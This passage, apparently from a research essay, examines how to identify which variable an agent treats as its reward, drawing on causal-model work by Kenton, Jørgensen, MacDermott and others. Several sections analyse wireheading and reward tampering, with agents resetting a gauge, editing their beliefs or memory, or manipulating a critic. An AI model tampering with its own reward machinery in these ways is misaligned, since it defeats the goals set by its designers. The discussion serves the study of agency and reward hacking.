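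An intervention on a total is also ambiguous. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes experiments that assigned patients to diets to raise or lower their total cholesterol. Some found that a higher total reduced heart disease and others found the opposite, because LDL and HDL both count toward the total but affect the disease differently. An intervention on W is ambiguous in the same way, since a meal and a heater might each raise W by 1, but only the meal feeds the creature.

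Beckers and colleagues repair the formalism by adding constraints, such as the requirement that the parts sum to the total, and an operation that disconnects a variable from its usual cause. In one example, a model contains the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a patient gets heatstroke at 40°C. The weather fixes the Celsius variable at 35, so setting the Fahrenheit variable to 104, which equals 40°C, has no solution. If the modeller first disconnects the Celsius variable from the weather, the constraint moves it to 40 and the patient gets heatstroke. Similarly, a scientist who claims to have set W must say whether they disconnected energy, warmth or both.

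Even that may not settle which intervention the scientist made, because a causal model doesn't specify which actions in the world count as which interventions. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate this problem with an imagined dialogue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* Sofia, who is sure that A causes B, tells Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A's distribution won't change. His first attempt fails to set B to 5. His second succeeds but also changes A, so she objects that he intervened on A as well. She accepts his action only once the result matches her prediction, so no experiment could prove her wrong. Jørgensen et al. prove that several attractive requirements for matching actions to interventions lead to this circularity when combined, so at least one must be dropped. A similar dispute could arise over an internal reward if one scientist stimulates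 a brain and reports that reward changed behaviour, and another replies that the stimulation also changed something else.

A reward made up of other states might still be a cause. Woodward's *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) defends the idea that higher-level properties can have effects, and argues that the standard objections hold the wrong things fixed when judging causal claims. A test of whether W affects learning should not hold energy and warmth fixed, because W could then never vary. So W might have causal arrows out of it even though none run into it from energy and warmth. The cholesterol experiments suggest a further condition, that a given change in W should have much the same effect whether it comes from energy or warmth.

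### Rewards that read beliefs

The published case closest to an internal reward developed from a 2011 thought experiment by Ring and Orseau. They imagined a delusion box, a device that lets an agent control its own observations. A reinforcement learning agent whose reward depends on those observations will use the box to produce the observations that give the most reward.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls this a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's rats, since in both cases an action raises the reward the agent receives. He adds that agents without reward signals can have no precise analogue, though the delusion box seems to him a natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to them. That extension is a choice about how to use the word. To apply even the extended meaning to a trained policy that runs without reward, someone must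 first work out what the policy is trying to achieve.

Hibbard's remedy is to define the agent's utility over its model of the world instead of its observations. He says he avoids methamphetamine, for example, because his model of the world predicts that using it would make him stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values both now. The remedy needs an accurate model, though he thinks agents without one will fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

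Everitt and colleagues turn this proposal into a belief-based reward, R(B_t; Θ). B_t is the agent's belief state, a summary of its past actions and observations that it uses to predict what it will observe next. The belief state may be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. Like an internal reward, a belief-based reward depends on the agent's own states, but a designer still supplies the function R.

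Predictive models can encode the same belief in different ways, which changes the reward computed from it. Suppose the hidden state is either 1 or 2, and the agent is 90% confident that it is 1. One model might represent this belief as (0.9, 0.1), and another might list the states in the opposite order, as (0.1, 0.9). Let the reward be the first number in the list. With the first model, the agent receives 0.9 for believing that the state is 1. With the second, it receives 0.1 for the same belief and would do better to bring about state 2. The reward function and the world have not changed, but the agent is now rewarded for the opposite behaviour. Further training could cause this switch, and so could the agent, by tampering with its predictive model.

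An agent that plans for changes to its objective may therefore want to preserve its predictive model, or to adjust the reward function whenever the model changes. An agent that ignores such changes has no instrumental goal to influence the model, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model is private. Both conditions are doubtful for a brain, because the parts that evaluate beliefs change over a lifetime, and beliefs can affect the body without any decision, as when fear makes the heart race.

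Even when those conditions hold, the reward function has to interpret the agent's belief states correctly, or the agent can game it by entering states that the function misinterprets. The beliefs also have to track the task, which is possible only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. This is possible in the gridworld with fake diamonds because the agent sees clearly at the start and can later clear its view again. Training a model to predict observations therefore encourages it to track where the real diamonds are.

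Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, are less confident that belief-based rewards prevent tampering. They imagine a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt, which it can avoid by closing its eyes. If the reward depends instead on what the robot believes, closing its eyes doesn't help, but a robot that can edit its own memory could insert the belief that the room is spotless. It could also replace the routine that updates its beliefs with one that always returns the most rewarding belief.

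The two papers reach different conclusions because their agents evaluate plans differently. Majha and colleagues' robot maximises the reward it will receive, which will depend on the edited belief. Everitt and colleagues' agent applies its current predictive model and reward function to the future, so it predicts a dirty room with a false record in memory. But to do this, it must run the reward function on beliefs it doesn't yet hold. The kind of brain-like agent Byrnes describes couldn't do that directly and would have to rely on its learned desires.

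Majha and colleagues place such agents on a spectrum. A dualistic agent, at one end, can affect only the state of the environment. A partially embedded agent can also affect parts of its own machinery, which the paper adds to the causal graph in stages. When the reward depends on the state, the agent has an incentive to change the reward signal or the reward function. When the reward depends on observations, the agent also has an incentive to change the observations and the function that produces them. When the reward depends on beliefs, this incentive extends to the belief and its update rule.

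Majha and colleagues define a partially embedded agent as vulnerable to wireheading if it behaves differently from a dualistic one. This definition is attractive for animals because it needs no intended reward function. However, it requires a line between the state of the environment and the agent's machinery, and Majha and colleagues call the line between state and observation a difficult modelling choice. They also concede that their definition may count some desirable changes as wireheading, such as an agent correcting a designer's mistake. For an animal, the placement of the line could decide whether eating counts as wireheading. Eating is an ordinary way to earn reward if the stomach belongs to the environment, but it is always wireheading if the stomach's fullness sensors belong to the reward machinery and eating acts on them directly.

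## Can experiments show which variable an agent treats as its reward?

Majha and colleagues define vulnerability to wireheading without reference to anyone's intentions, but applying their definition requires knowing where the agent's reward is. For an animal, or a network whose reward nobody has located, an observer has to find it.

Behaviour observed without intervention doesn't determine an agent's reward, as Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They also point out that one can describe any system with outputs as if it pursued a goal. For example, a utility function that gives every outcome the same value makes all behaviour optimal, as Jørgensen and colleagues note. The forager is a milder case. As long as it never presses the reset, its gauge always matches its energy, so no record of its movements can show which of the two it is pursuing.

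Kenton and colleagues therefore rely on experiments. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The experimenter starts with a list of variables that aren't labelled as decisions or rewards, changes how some of them work, and checks which others adapt.

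### Making the rules part of the model

The graph of an ordinary structural causal model leaves out the functions that determine its variables. Kenton and colleagues add them by giving each ordinary variable V a mechanism variable, M_V, whose value is the rule by which V depends on its direct causes. If V is a decision, M_V is the agent's decision rule. If V is a mouse's final position on an icy floor, M_V includes how slippery the ice is. Each M_V has an arrow to its V.

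Arrows can also run between mechanism variables. Causal models usually assume that changing one rule leaves all the others as they were, but this fails when the model includes an agent, because an agent's decision rule depends on how the rest of the world works. An arrow from M_W to M_D means that the agent would decide by a different rule if W worked differently. Arrows between mechanism variables may form cycles, as when two players adapt to each other's strategies, although arrows between ordinary variables still may not.

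The experimenter can therefore intervene in two ways. One is to change M_W, and so how W works, before the agent settles on a decision rule, so the agent knows about the change and can adapt. The other is to change W itself after the agent has settled on its rule, when it is too late for the agent to adapt. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) calls these pre-policy and post-policy interventions.

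In practice, an agent might learn about a change through repeated trials. An experimenter intervenes on M_W by changing the rule for W on every trial and recording the agent's behaviour once it has finished learning. Changing W on a single later trial is an intervention on W alone. Kenton and colleagues add that measuring a mechanism exactly would take infinitely many trials.

If someone secretly jams the forager's gauge for one trial, a forager that maximises the gauge reading will still go to the food, just as one that maximises energy would. The forager that maximises the reading has a reason to behave differently only if it knows the gauge is jammed.

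### From arrows to decisions and utilities

To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter fixes every variable except V, including the mechanism variables, and then changes W alone. If the distribution of V changes, W must affect V directly, because every other variable stayed fixed. The experimenter repeats the test with the other variables fixed at different values, and draws the arrow if the distribution of V changes in even one case. Kenton and colleagues call this method leave-one-out causal discovery.

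An arrow into a decision rule may come from something the agent values or from something that is only a means to it. To separate them, Kenton and colleagues define an arrow from M_W to M_D as terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. M_D still responds to M_W after the experimenter has cut W off from its direct effects.
2. M_D stops responding to M_W if the experimenter cuts D off from its own direct effects.

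The experimenter cuts a variable off from its direct effects by giving each effect a new rule that doesn't depend on any of its usual causes, and makes sure the agent knows about the new rules. The first condition excludes variables that matter to the agent only because of what they lead to. The second condition checks that the decision rule adapts because of what the decision brings about.

The terminal edges then determine the labels. If a terminal edge runs from M_W to M_D, then D is a decision and W is a utility. A variable whose mechanism has no terminal edges is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, directly or through other decisions and utilities, belong to the same agent.

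### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares. Its decision D is whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse's position X matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The arrows between the ordinary variables are D → X → U.

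If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese if it ends up on the right and the cheese is there, or if it slips to the left and the cheese is there instead. Its probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. The experimenter can change the ice, the cheese or both.

| Probability that the mouse goes where it chose | Probability that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Best choice |
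|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Right |

The first two rows differ only in where the cheese tends to be, and the mouse changes its choice, so there is an arrow from M_U to M_D. The first and third rows differ only in the ice, so there is also an arrow from M_X to M_D.

The arrow from M_X is not terminal. If the experimenter cuts X off from U by giving the mouse cheese half the time, wherever it is, the mouse's position no longer matters and it stops adapting to the ice. The arrow from M_U is terminal. It meets the first condition because U has no effects in the model to cut, and the second because a mouse that lands in a random square regardless of its choice has no reason to adapt to where the cheese is. The procedure therefore correctly labels D a decision, U a utility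 and X a chance variable.

### Telling the two foragers apart

The same procedure can distinguish the energy-maximising forager from the gauge-maximising one. Kenton and colleagues don't discuss this example, but the results follow from their definitions.

As before, the arrows between the ordinary variables are D → E, E → G and D → G. M_E describes how likely each decision is to yield food, and M_G is the rule for the gauge. If several decisions are equally good, we assume the forager presses reset.

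The experimenter can disable the reset, so that the gauge always copies energy. Pressing reset then yields neither food nor a high reading. The experimenter can also swap the food sites, so that going left yields food with probability 0.2 and going right yields it with probability 0.8. Finally, the experimenter can fix the gauge at 0. The forager knows about every change.

| Gauge rule | Food sites | Energy-maximiser chooses | Gauge-maximiser chooses |
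|---|---|---|---|
| Reset works | Usual | Left | Reset |
| Reset disabled | Usual | Left | Left |
| Reset disabled | Swapped | Right | Right |
| Fixed at 0 | Usual | Left | Reset |
| Fixed at 0 | Swapped | Right | Reset |

With the reset disabled, swapping the food sites makes both foragers switch from left to right, so both graphs have an arrow from M_E to M_D. If the experimenter had tested only with the reset working, they could have missed this arrow for the gauge-maximiser, because it would have pressed reset whichever site was better.

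Fixing the gauge removes energy's only direct effect. The energy-maximiser still follows the food, so its arrow from M_E meets the first condition. The gauge-maximiser followed the food only to raise the reading, so it stops when every decision gives the same reading.

The first two rows differ only in the gauge rule. The gauge-maximiser responds to this difference, so its graph has an arrow from M_G to M_D. G has no effects in the model, so this arrow meets the first condition. The energy-maximiser goes left in both rows and would also ignore any other change to the gauge rule.

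The second condition still has to be checked. If neither energy nor the gauge depends on the decision, all decisions are equally good and either forager presses reset. No further change to how energy or the gauge works will change what either forager does, so the arrows from M_E for the energy-maximiser and from M_G for the gauge-maximiser are terminal. The procedure therefore labels E as the energy-maximiser's utility and G as the gauge-maximiser's, without anyone marking a reward in advance.

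### Leaving the gauge out

An experimenter who doesn't know about the gauge would model only D and E. The gauge would still affect the forager's behaviour, but the experimenter could not set its value or change its rule.

If the reset is disabled, the gauge-maximiser follows the food when the sites swap. Energy now has no effects in the model, so the arrow from M_E to M_D meets the first condition automatically. It also meets the second, because a forager whose decisions don't affect its energy can't affect its gauge either. The procedure therefore labels energy as the utility, and the gauge-maximiser looks exactly like an energy-maximiser.

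If the reset works, the gauge-maximiser presses it wherever the food is. Even if the experimenter makes going left certain to yield food, the gauge reads 1 after either decision, and the forager breaks the tie by pressing reset. M_D never changes with M_E, so the procedure finds no decision, no utility and no agent. If ties went to left instead, the forager would go left when food there was certain, so there would be an arrow from M_E to M_D. But this arrow would fail the second condition, because even with energy cut off from the decision, the forager would go left if its energy were always 1 and press reset if it were always 0. The procedure would therefore still find no agent.

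The first of these errors fits a general pattern that Kenton and colleagues describe. If a utility is missing from the model but its direct causes are present, the procedure labels those causes as utilities. Similarly, if a decision is missing, the procedure labels its direct effects as decisions. In one of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which then gives correct or incorrect readings. The procedure labels the blueprint as the decision when all three variables are in the model, but labels the thermometer as the decision when the blueprint is left out.

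The case where no agent appears fails for a different reason. Kenton and colleagues say that including a variable on the path from a decision to the utility is sufficient to detect the decision, if that variable matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour. Energy is on such a path to the gauge, but energy no longer matters once the reset works.

The first error is harder to notice than the second. An experimenter who expects a forager to want food will get that result, and nothing in the data suggests that a variable is missing. The experimenter will discover the mistake only if the forager finds a working reset.

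### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph if the real system satisfies five assumptions:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, and each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent. Two of them are connected if the decision can affect the utility without passing through another utility of the same agent.
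2. Agents maximise expected utility in every situation, including after any change to how the world works.
3. An agent always breaks ties in the same order, so it never switches between equally good decision rules without a reason.
4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal edges coming in.
5. The experimenter can make each variable follow any deterministic rule relating it to its direct causes.

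Under these assumptions, the procedure finds the right arrows, labels the right variables as decisions and utilities, and assigns them to the right agents. The theorem doesn't cover a model without the gauge, because that model leaves out the gauge-maximiser's utility.

The proof relies on an experimenter with enough control to make any utility depend on a decision in a simple way. Suppose D is a choice between 0 and 1 that can affect the agent's utility U. By the fifth assumption, the experimenter can make each variable on the path from D to U copy the one before it, and keep all other variables from depending on D. The agent then chooses 1. If the experimenter reverses the rule for U, the agent chooses 0, so M_D responds to M_U and would do so even if U were cut off from its effects.

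If the experimenter instead cuts D off from its effects, every choice has the same expected utility, and the fixed tie-breaking order keeps the agent from switching. The edge is therefore terminal. Conversely, if W is not a utility and the experimenter cuts it off from its effects, changing how W works can't change the agent's expected utility, so no terminal edge starts from M_W.

Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive, and give two examples that break it. In one, a human and a robot share a utility, and the procedure treats them as a single agent. In the other, each of two agents can make decisions that affect only the other's utility, and the procedure misses one of the agents.

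### Brains and large networks

All five assumptions are easy to satisfy in a forager invented as an example, but most would be hard to satisfy in a brain or a large neural network. Kenton and colleagues test neither system, so what follows is an inference from their requirements.

These experiments require a clear way to measure and set every variable and every mechanism. In a brain, setting the mechanism of an internal signal would mean replacing the rule that produces it, holding every other rule fixed, and waiting for the animal to adapt. Engineers have much better access to an artificial network, since they can read and overwrite the activity of any unit. But they still need to know which groups of units form a meaningful variable, and they may have to retrain the network after each change to a mechanism.

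The fifth assumption quickly becomes more demanding as the number of inputs grows. The forager's gauge depends on six combinations of three possible decisions and two energy levels. Each combination can produce a reading of 0 or 1, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. An on-off unit with ten on-off inputs has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. The experimenter wouldn't have to try them all, but the theorem assumes that any of them could be put in place.

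Animals also explore, form habits and fail to notice changes, which makes the second assumption doubtful. If an animal doesn't respond when the food moves, it may not care about food, or it may not have learned where the food went. The third assumption also matters, because a gauge-maximiser that broke ties differently from one day to the next could seem to respond to the food when it was only switching between equally good options.

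The first and fourth assumptions concern how many agents there are. Parts of a brain that serve the same reward might be classified as one agent, like the human and the robot. A circuit that adjusts itself to reduce its own errors might be classified as a separate agent, like the critic in an actor-critic system.

A learned reward function also causes trouble for the path rule. Kenton and colleagues show this with the earlier proposal to reward a recommender system for predicted clicks. If engineers trained the prediction model on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommended posts will change the model's predictions and therefore the reward's mechanism. The system's policy may then adapt to how its posts influence people, which the ordinary graph doesn't show.

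Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path rule is reliable only when no mechanism other than a decision rule has an incoming arrow. An internal reward could easily violate this condition. For example, if the forager's gauge becomes more sensitive when food is scarce, there is an arrow from M_E to M_G, and the forager's policy can depend on the food supply through the gauge's calibration as well as its current reading.

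### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticise the procedure as theoretical and hard to apply. Two of them, MacDermott and Everitt, also worked on the procedure. They object that it doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model of a mouse can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only if those variables are included. They also object that the utility must already be in the model and that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer.

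Their alternative measures how well a candidate utility predicts the agent's behaviour. For each level of expected utility the agent could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts what the agent does. The score is the average logarithm of the probability this policy gives to the agent's choices, minus the same average for guessing uniformly at random. In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is to its left or its right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Its score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

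This measure is easier to apply, but without interventions it cannot distinguish the two foragers while the reset is disabled. The gauge reading then always equals energy, so both utilities predict the same behaviour and receive the same score.

Even with a working reset, MacDermott and colleagues' basic measure does not distinguish the gauge from energy as the forager's goal. A gauge-maximising forager always presses the reset, which is the best of its three options for the gauge and the worst for energy. The measure gives the maximum score to a policy that is uniquely best or uniquely worst for a utility, because either is unlikely to be an accident. The forager therefore scores ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for both utilities. MacDermott and colleagues suggest an optional correction that makes the score negative if the agent does worse than random choice. With that correction, the forager still scores 1.10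 for the gauge but scores −1.10 for energy.

The main drawback, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, is that the scores describe behaviour under the conditions in which it was observed and may not hold under others. They suggest applying the measure to data from interventions, but leave this for later work. For an internal reward, the interventions would still have to separate the reward from whatever normally accompanies it.

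### Frozen policies and learned desires

A thermostat turns on a heater when the room is cold. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, it is not an agent on its own by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

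The same applies to most policies trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose engineers train a robotic forager to go left and then freeze its policy. If they swap the food sites, it still goes left. Because its decision rule doesn't respond to any such change, the procedure finds no agent. If they retrain the forager after each change, its decision rule does respond, and the procedure can identify a utility. But this utility is what the training process optimises, which may not be what the frozen policy would pursue in a new situation.

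A policy with frozen parameters may still change its behaviour in response to what it observes. A language model, for instance, might read that the food sites have swapped and change its plan without further training. Whether this counts as adaptation depends on whether the modeller treats the change of plan as a new decision rule or as the old rule applied to new information. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues more generally that whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes in its behaviour one chooses to count.

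The choice affects the answer for an agent with learned desires, like the one Byrnes describes. Suppose a forager's reward is its gauge reading, but it has come to want food. An experimenter fixes the gauge at 0, tells the forager, and then tells it each time the food moves. The forager keeps following the food because it still wants it, so the procedure labels energy as the forager's utility.

If the experimenter instead lets the forager learn from many trials with the gauge fixed at 0, every meal brings less reward than the forager expected. Its desire for food fades, and eventually it stops following the food. The procedure then labels the gauge as the utility. Because this experiment lets learning change the forager's desires, it identifies the reward that drives that learning, whereas the first experiment left those desires unchanged and identified what the forager plans for.

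## Is there only one right answer about what the agent's reward is?

The two labels for this forager's utility don't conflict, because one refers to what drives its learning and the other to what it plans for. Other disagreements about an agent's reward are harder to resolve, because they come from the modeller's choices and may remain however much data we collect.

### Rewards that fit anything

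A constant reward is the easiest to find, because it makes all behaviour optimal. Jørgensen and colleagues count a variable as an agent if its decision rule is always a best response to some utility function, so if the utility can be constant, every variable in every model is an agent. This description makes no false predictions only because it is compatible with any behaviour.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour adapts, meaning that the probabilities of its choices, given what it observes, differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A forager that always goes left fails this condition. The gauge-maximiser passes, because it presses the reset when the reset works and goes left when it doesn't.

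The condition excludes variables that never adapt, but it doesn't determine which utility function an adaptive variable has. As written, it even allows the gauge-maximiser to be a non-trivial agent with a constant utility, since any way of adapting is optimal when utility is constant. To exclude constant utilities, we have to require that the utility help predict behaviour, as the measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues does. Under a constant utility, the most random policy chooses uniformly among actions, so the utility predicts behaviour no better than chance and scores 0.

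### What behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. A reward function is identifiable if enough data would determine it. It isn't identifiable from behaviour alone, so researchers add interventions or a further principle, such as the preference for simple rewards that *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* mentions.

For example, suppose a forager starts two steps from some food and can walk for as long as it likes. One candidate reward gives 1 when the forager reaches the food. Another gives 0.5 for each step closer and subtracts 0.5 for each step away. Under either reward, a walk that ends at the food earns 1 in total and any other walk earns less, so the forager walks to the food. An experimenter can find out which reward it has by putting a fence one step short of the food. A forager rewarded only for reaching the food now has no reason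 to move, but one rewarded for each step closer walks to the fence and earns 0.5.

This experiment works only if the forager is good at getting what it wants. The gauge-maximiser may want a high reading and choose the best plan for getting one, or it may want a low reading and always choose the worst plan for its own goal. Reversing both the goal and the way it chooses plans leaves its behaviour unchanged, so no experiment can distinguish the two descriptions, and natural selection wouldn't favour one over the other either.

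Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that agents maximise expected utility. Without that assumption, choosing the simplest description is not enough to identify the agent's reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue in their 2018 paper *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In the forager's case, the reversed description only adds two minus signs to the ordinary one, so simplicity hardly counts against it.

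### One agent or two

Someone who has measured everything in a system may still be able to describe it in more than one way. Actor-critic systems, which resemble common models of how brains learn from reward, are an example.

Suppose the forager has an actor and a critic. As before, it finds food with probability 0.8 on the left and 0.2 on the right. A reward signal R fires with probability 0.9 if the forager has eaten and 0.1 if it hasn't. An accurate critic predicts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for left and 0.26 for right, so the actor goes left.

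Modeled at a fine grain, the system contains two agents, an actor and a critic. The actor's utility is Y, the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)². If an experimenter holds the critic's predictions fixed and swaps the food sites, the actor still goes left, because it responds to the food's location only through those predictions.

At a coarse grain, there is one agent that maximises R. Kenton and colleagues proposed this model, and Jørgensen and colleagues justify it with causal abstraction. They translate the values of the detailed model's variables into those of the simple model with a mapping τ, and translate interventions with another mapping ω. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

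the distribution of τ(V) after y = the distribution of V* after ω(y),

where V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the simple one. In other words, one can intervene on the detailed model and then simplify the result, or simplify the intervention and apply it to the simple model, and the probabilities come out the same.

For the actor-critic system, the mappings keep the action, state and reward unchanged and leave out the critic. If the experimenter swaps the food sites and lets the system adapt, the critic in the detailed model learns to predict 0.26 for left and 0.74 for right, and the actor goes right. In the simple model, the agent compares the same two expected rewards and also goes right. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the models agree whatever the probabilities are, and that every intervention on the simple model has a counterpart in the detailed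 one.

A third description wrongly treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as an ordinary chance variable. Neither the state nor the reward then lies on a directed path from the critic's decision to its utility, so the path rule implies that the system isn't trying to influence either. Kenton and colleagues credit Paul Christiano with raising this case as an objection to reading incentives from causal graphs. Their procedure rules out this description because it shows that the actor adapts too.

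### When a group is one agent

Two agents that share a reward can't always be modelled as one. Jørgensen and colleagues consider two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would pick 1 and 1. Separate agents may get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone, so the single-agent model isn't an abstraction of the pair. It becomes one if each agent chooses assuming the other will respond as well as it can. Whether two brain regions that serve the same reward form one agent may therefore depend on how they adapt to each other.

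The same paper tests group agency in a simulation of five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on pollution levels. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Their baseline always predicted the original levels. The model's error was 89% lower than the baseline's when countries took the median vote, but 9% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. The simulation is deliberately simple, but it shows that evidence can support or undermine a coarse description.

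### Interfering with the critic

The proof for the actor-critic system doesn't cover interventions on the critic, because the simple model has no critic. It therefore leaves out a place where tampering could occur. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Jørgensen and colleagues discuss tampering with the critic, but one can extend their example to include it.

Suppose a berry makes the critic predict a reward of 1 for going right, regardless of what is there. If somebody feeds the berry to the forager, the actor goes right and gets an expected reward of only 0.26. The single-agent model wrongly predicts that the forager will still go left.

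Suppose the forager can choose whether to eat the berry. In the detailed model, a path runs from this choice through the critic to the actor's utility, and eating the berry raises that utility from 0.74 to 1. Influencing the critic can therefore be an instrumental goal. If R is the utility instead, eating the berry is just a mistake, because it lowers the expected reward from 0.74 to 0.26.

Whether the forager eats the berry depends on how the critic rates that choice. A critic that has learned from the rewards that followed will rate it 0.26. One that has learned from its own later predictions, as the critic does in many actor-critic algorithms, may rate it 1. The single-agent model is therefore safe to use only if the agent's actions can't affect the critic except through the rewards it learns from.

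### Scoring candidate rewards

If several rewards remain possible, they can be compared by how well each predicts the agent's behaviour. The result shouldn't depend on the units of utility, since doubling every payoff doesn't change which plans are best. But it does depend on them under one standard formula, which makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. If a mouse always goes to the cheese, the formula gives its actions an average log-probability of −0.13 with payoffs of +1 and −1, but −0.018 with payoffs of +2 and −2, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed even though it behaves the same way. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by comparing the mouse with policies at every level of competence, which gives both sets of payoffs the same score.

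When there is no specific candidate utility function, they suggest searching a whole class of them for the best fit. A high score means less as the class grows. For example, a forager that always presses the reset gets the maximum score both for the gauge reading and for a utility function that equals 1 whenever it presses the reset, regardless of what the gauge shows.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such measures can't reveal an objective property of the agent. In one of their examples, the cheese is a black hole, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Random behaviour then works as well as any other, and they suggest that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one formalises the case. But the measure gives a definite answer if both moves have the same utility: the score is 0, as it is for a constant.

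That score doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in the black hole, because the situation doesn't test what the mouse wants. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that in a similar case, with no cheese, every possible behaviour scores 0. Another method, which they attribute to Everitt and colleagues (2025), first estimates what an agent is capable of and then checks whether it uses those capabilities. This helps to distinguish a forager that doesn't want to press the reset from one that can't.

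A harder problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that heads for some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. An experimenter can test each distinction, for example by swapping in another kind of cheese, but there is always another condition to add. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes only how well a model fits a system. Their examples show that no finite set of tests will settle every detail of a goal, but it doesn't follow that all candidate goals are equally good. With a working reset, we can still tell from the forager's behaviour whether its goal is the gauge or energy.

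Rajcic and Søgaard also object that these measures become impractical when agents adapt to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to predict what the other will do, and the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. This makes a score very hard to compute, but they acknowledge that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

### Looking inside the network

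An observer with access to a network's internals might try to find its reward there instead of inferring it from behaviour. One tool is a probe, a separate program trained to read some property of a network from its internal activity or its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work by Xu and Rivera (2024), who trained probes on the activity of networks that had learned from either sparse or frequent feedback. They took sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. Such probes may help detect whether a network has a goal, but they don't show which variable works as its reward.

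Rajcic and Søgaard tried to identify networks' goals from their raw weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and used linear and non-linear probes to predict which task each network had learned. Neither type of probe did better than chance. They argue that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that their weights share no recognisable pattern.

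The experiment is weak evidence about internal rewards. The networks sorted data points and didn't need to compute any reward while they ran, so there may have been no reward variable to find. The researchers also probed the weights, not the networks' activity, and didn't intervene on anything. Even if reward looks different in every brain, someone could still locate it in a particular brain.

Another difficulty is that a goal may depend partly on the outside world. In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a mouse has learned to find cheese but represents it only as something yellow. A probe that found the yellow signal would show what guides the mouse but not why following it is usually useful. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who found cells in mice that track progress through a task. A mouse might therefore behave in a goal-directed way without representing the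 goal separately.

### Mappings that find too much

Causal abstraction is a stricter test than a probe because the supposed reward has to respond to interventions in the right way. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that sufficiently flexible mappings can find almost any algorithm in a network.

Suppose a network has a different pattern of activity for every situation it encounters. A researcher could write a table that assigns each pattern the gauge reading for that situation, and claim that the network represents the gauge. The researcher could use another table to make the same claim about energy. Intervening on the supposed gauge may not expose the error, because the researcher also chooses which patterns count as setting it to 1, and could choose patterns that produce the predicted behaviour. The dispute between Sofia and Omar was circular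 in a similar way.

Researchers usually respond by restricting the mappings, often to linear ones, in which the supposed reward is a weighted sum of the units' activity. This excludes arbitrary tables, but it assumes that the network stores reward in that form. Jørgensen and colleagues require each variable in the simple model to correspond to a separate set of detailed variables. They place no further limits on how interventions are translated, and believe any such limits should come from the context.

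Researchers could test a claim about an agent's internal reward by using some experiments to choose a mapping from internal states to reward values. They could then check whether the mapping predicts the results of other experiments, including how the agent learns when its supposed reward changes. There would be no particular reason to expect a lookup table made to fit the first set of results to fit the second.

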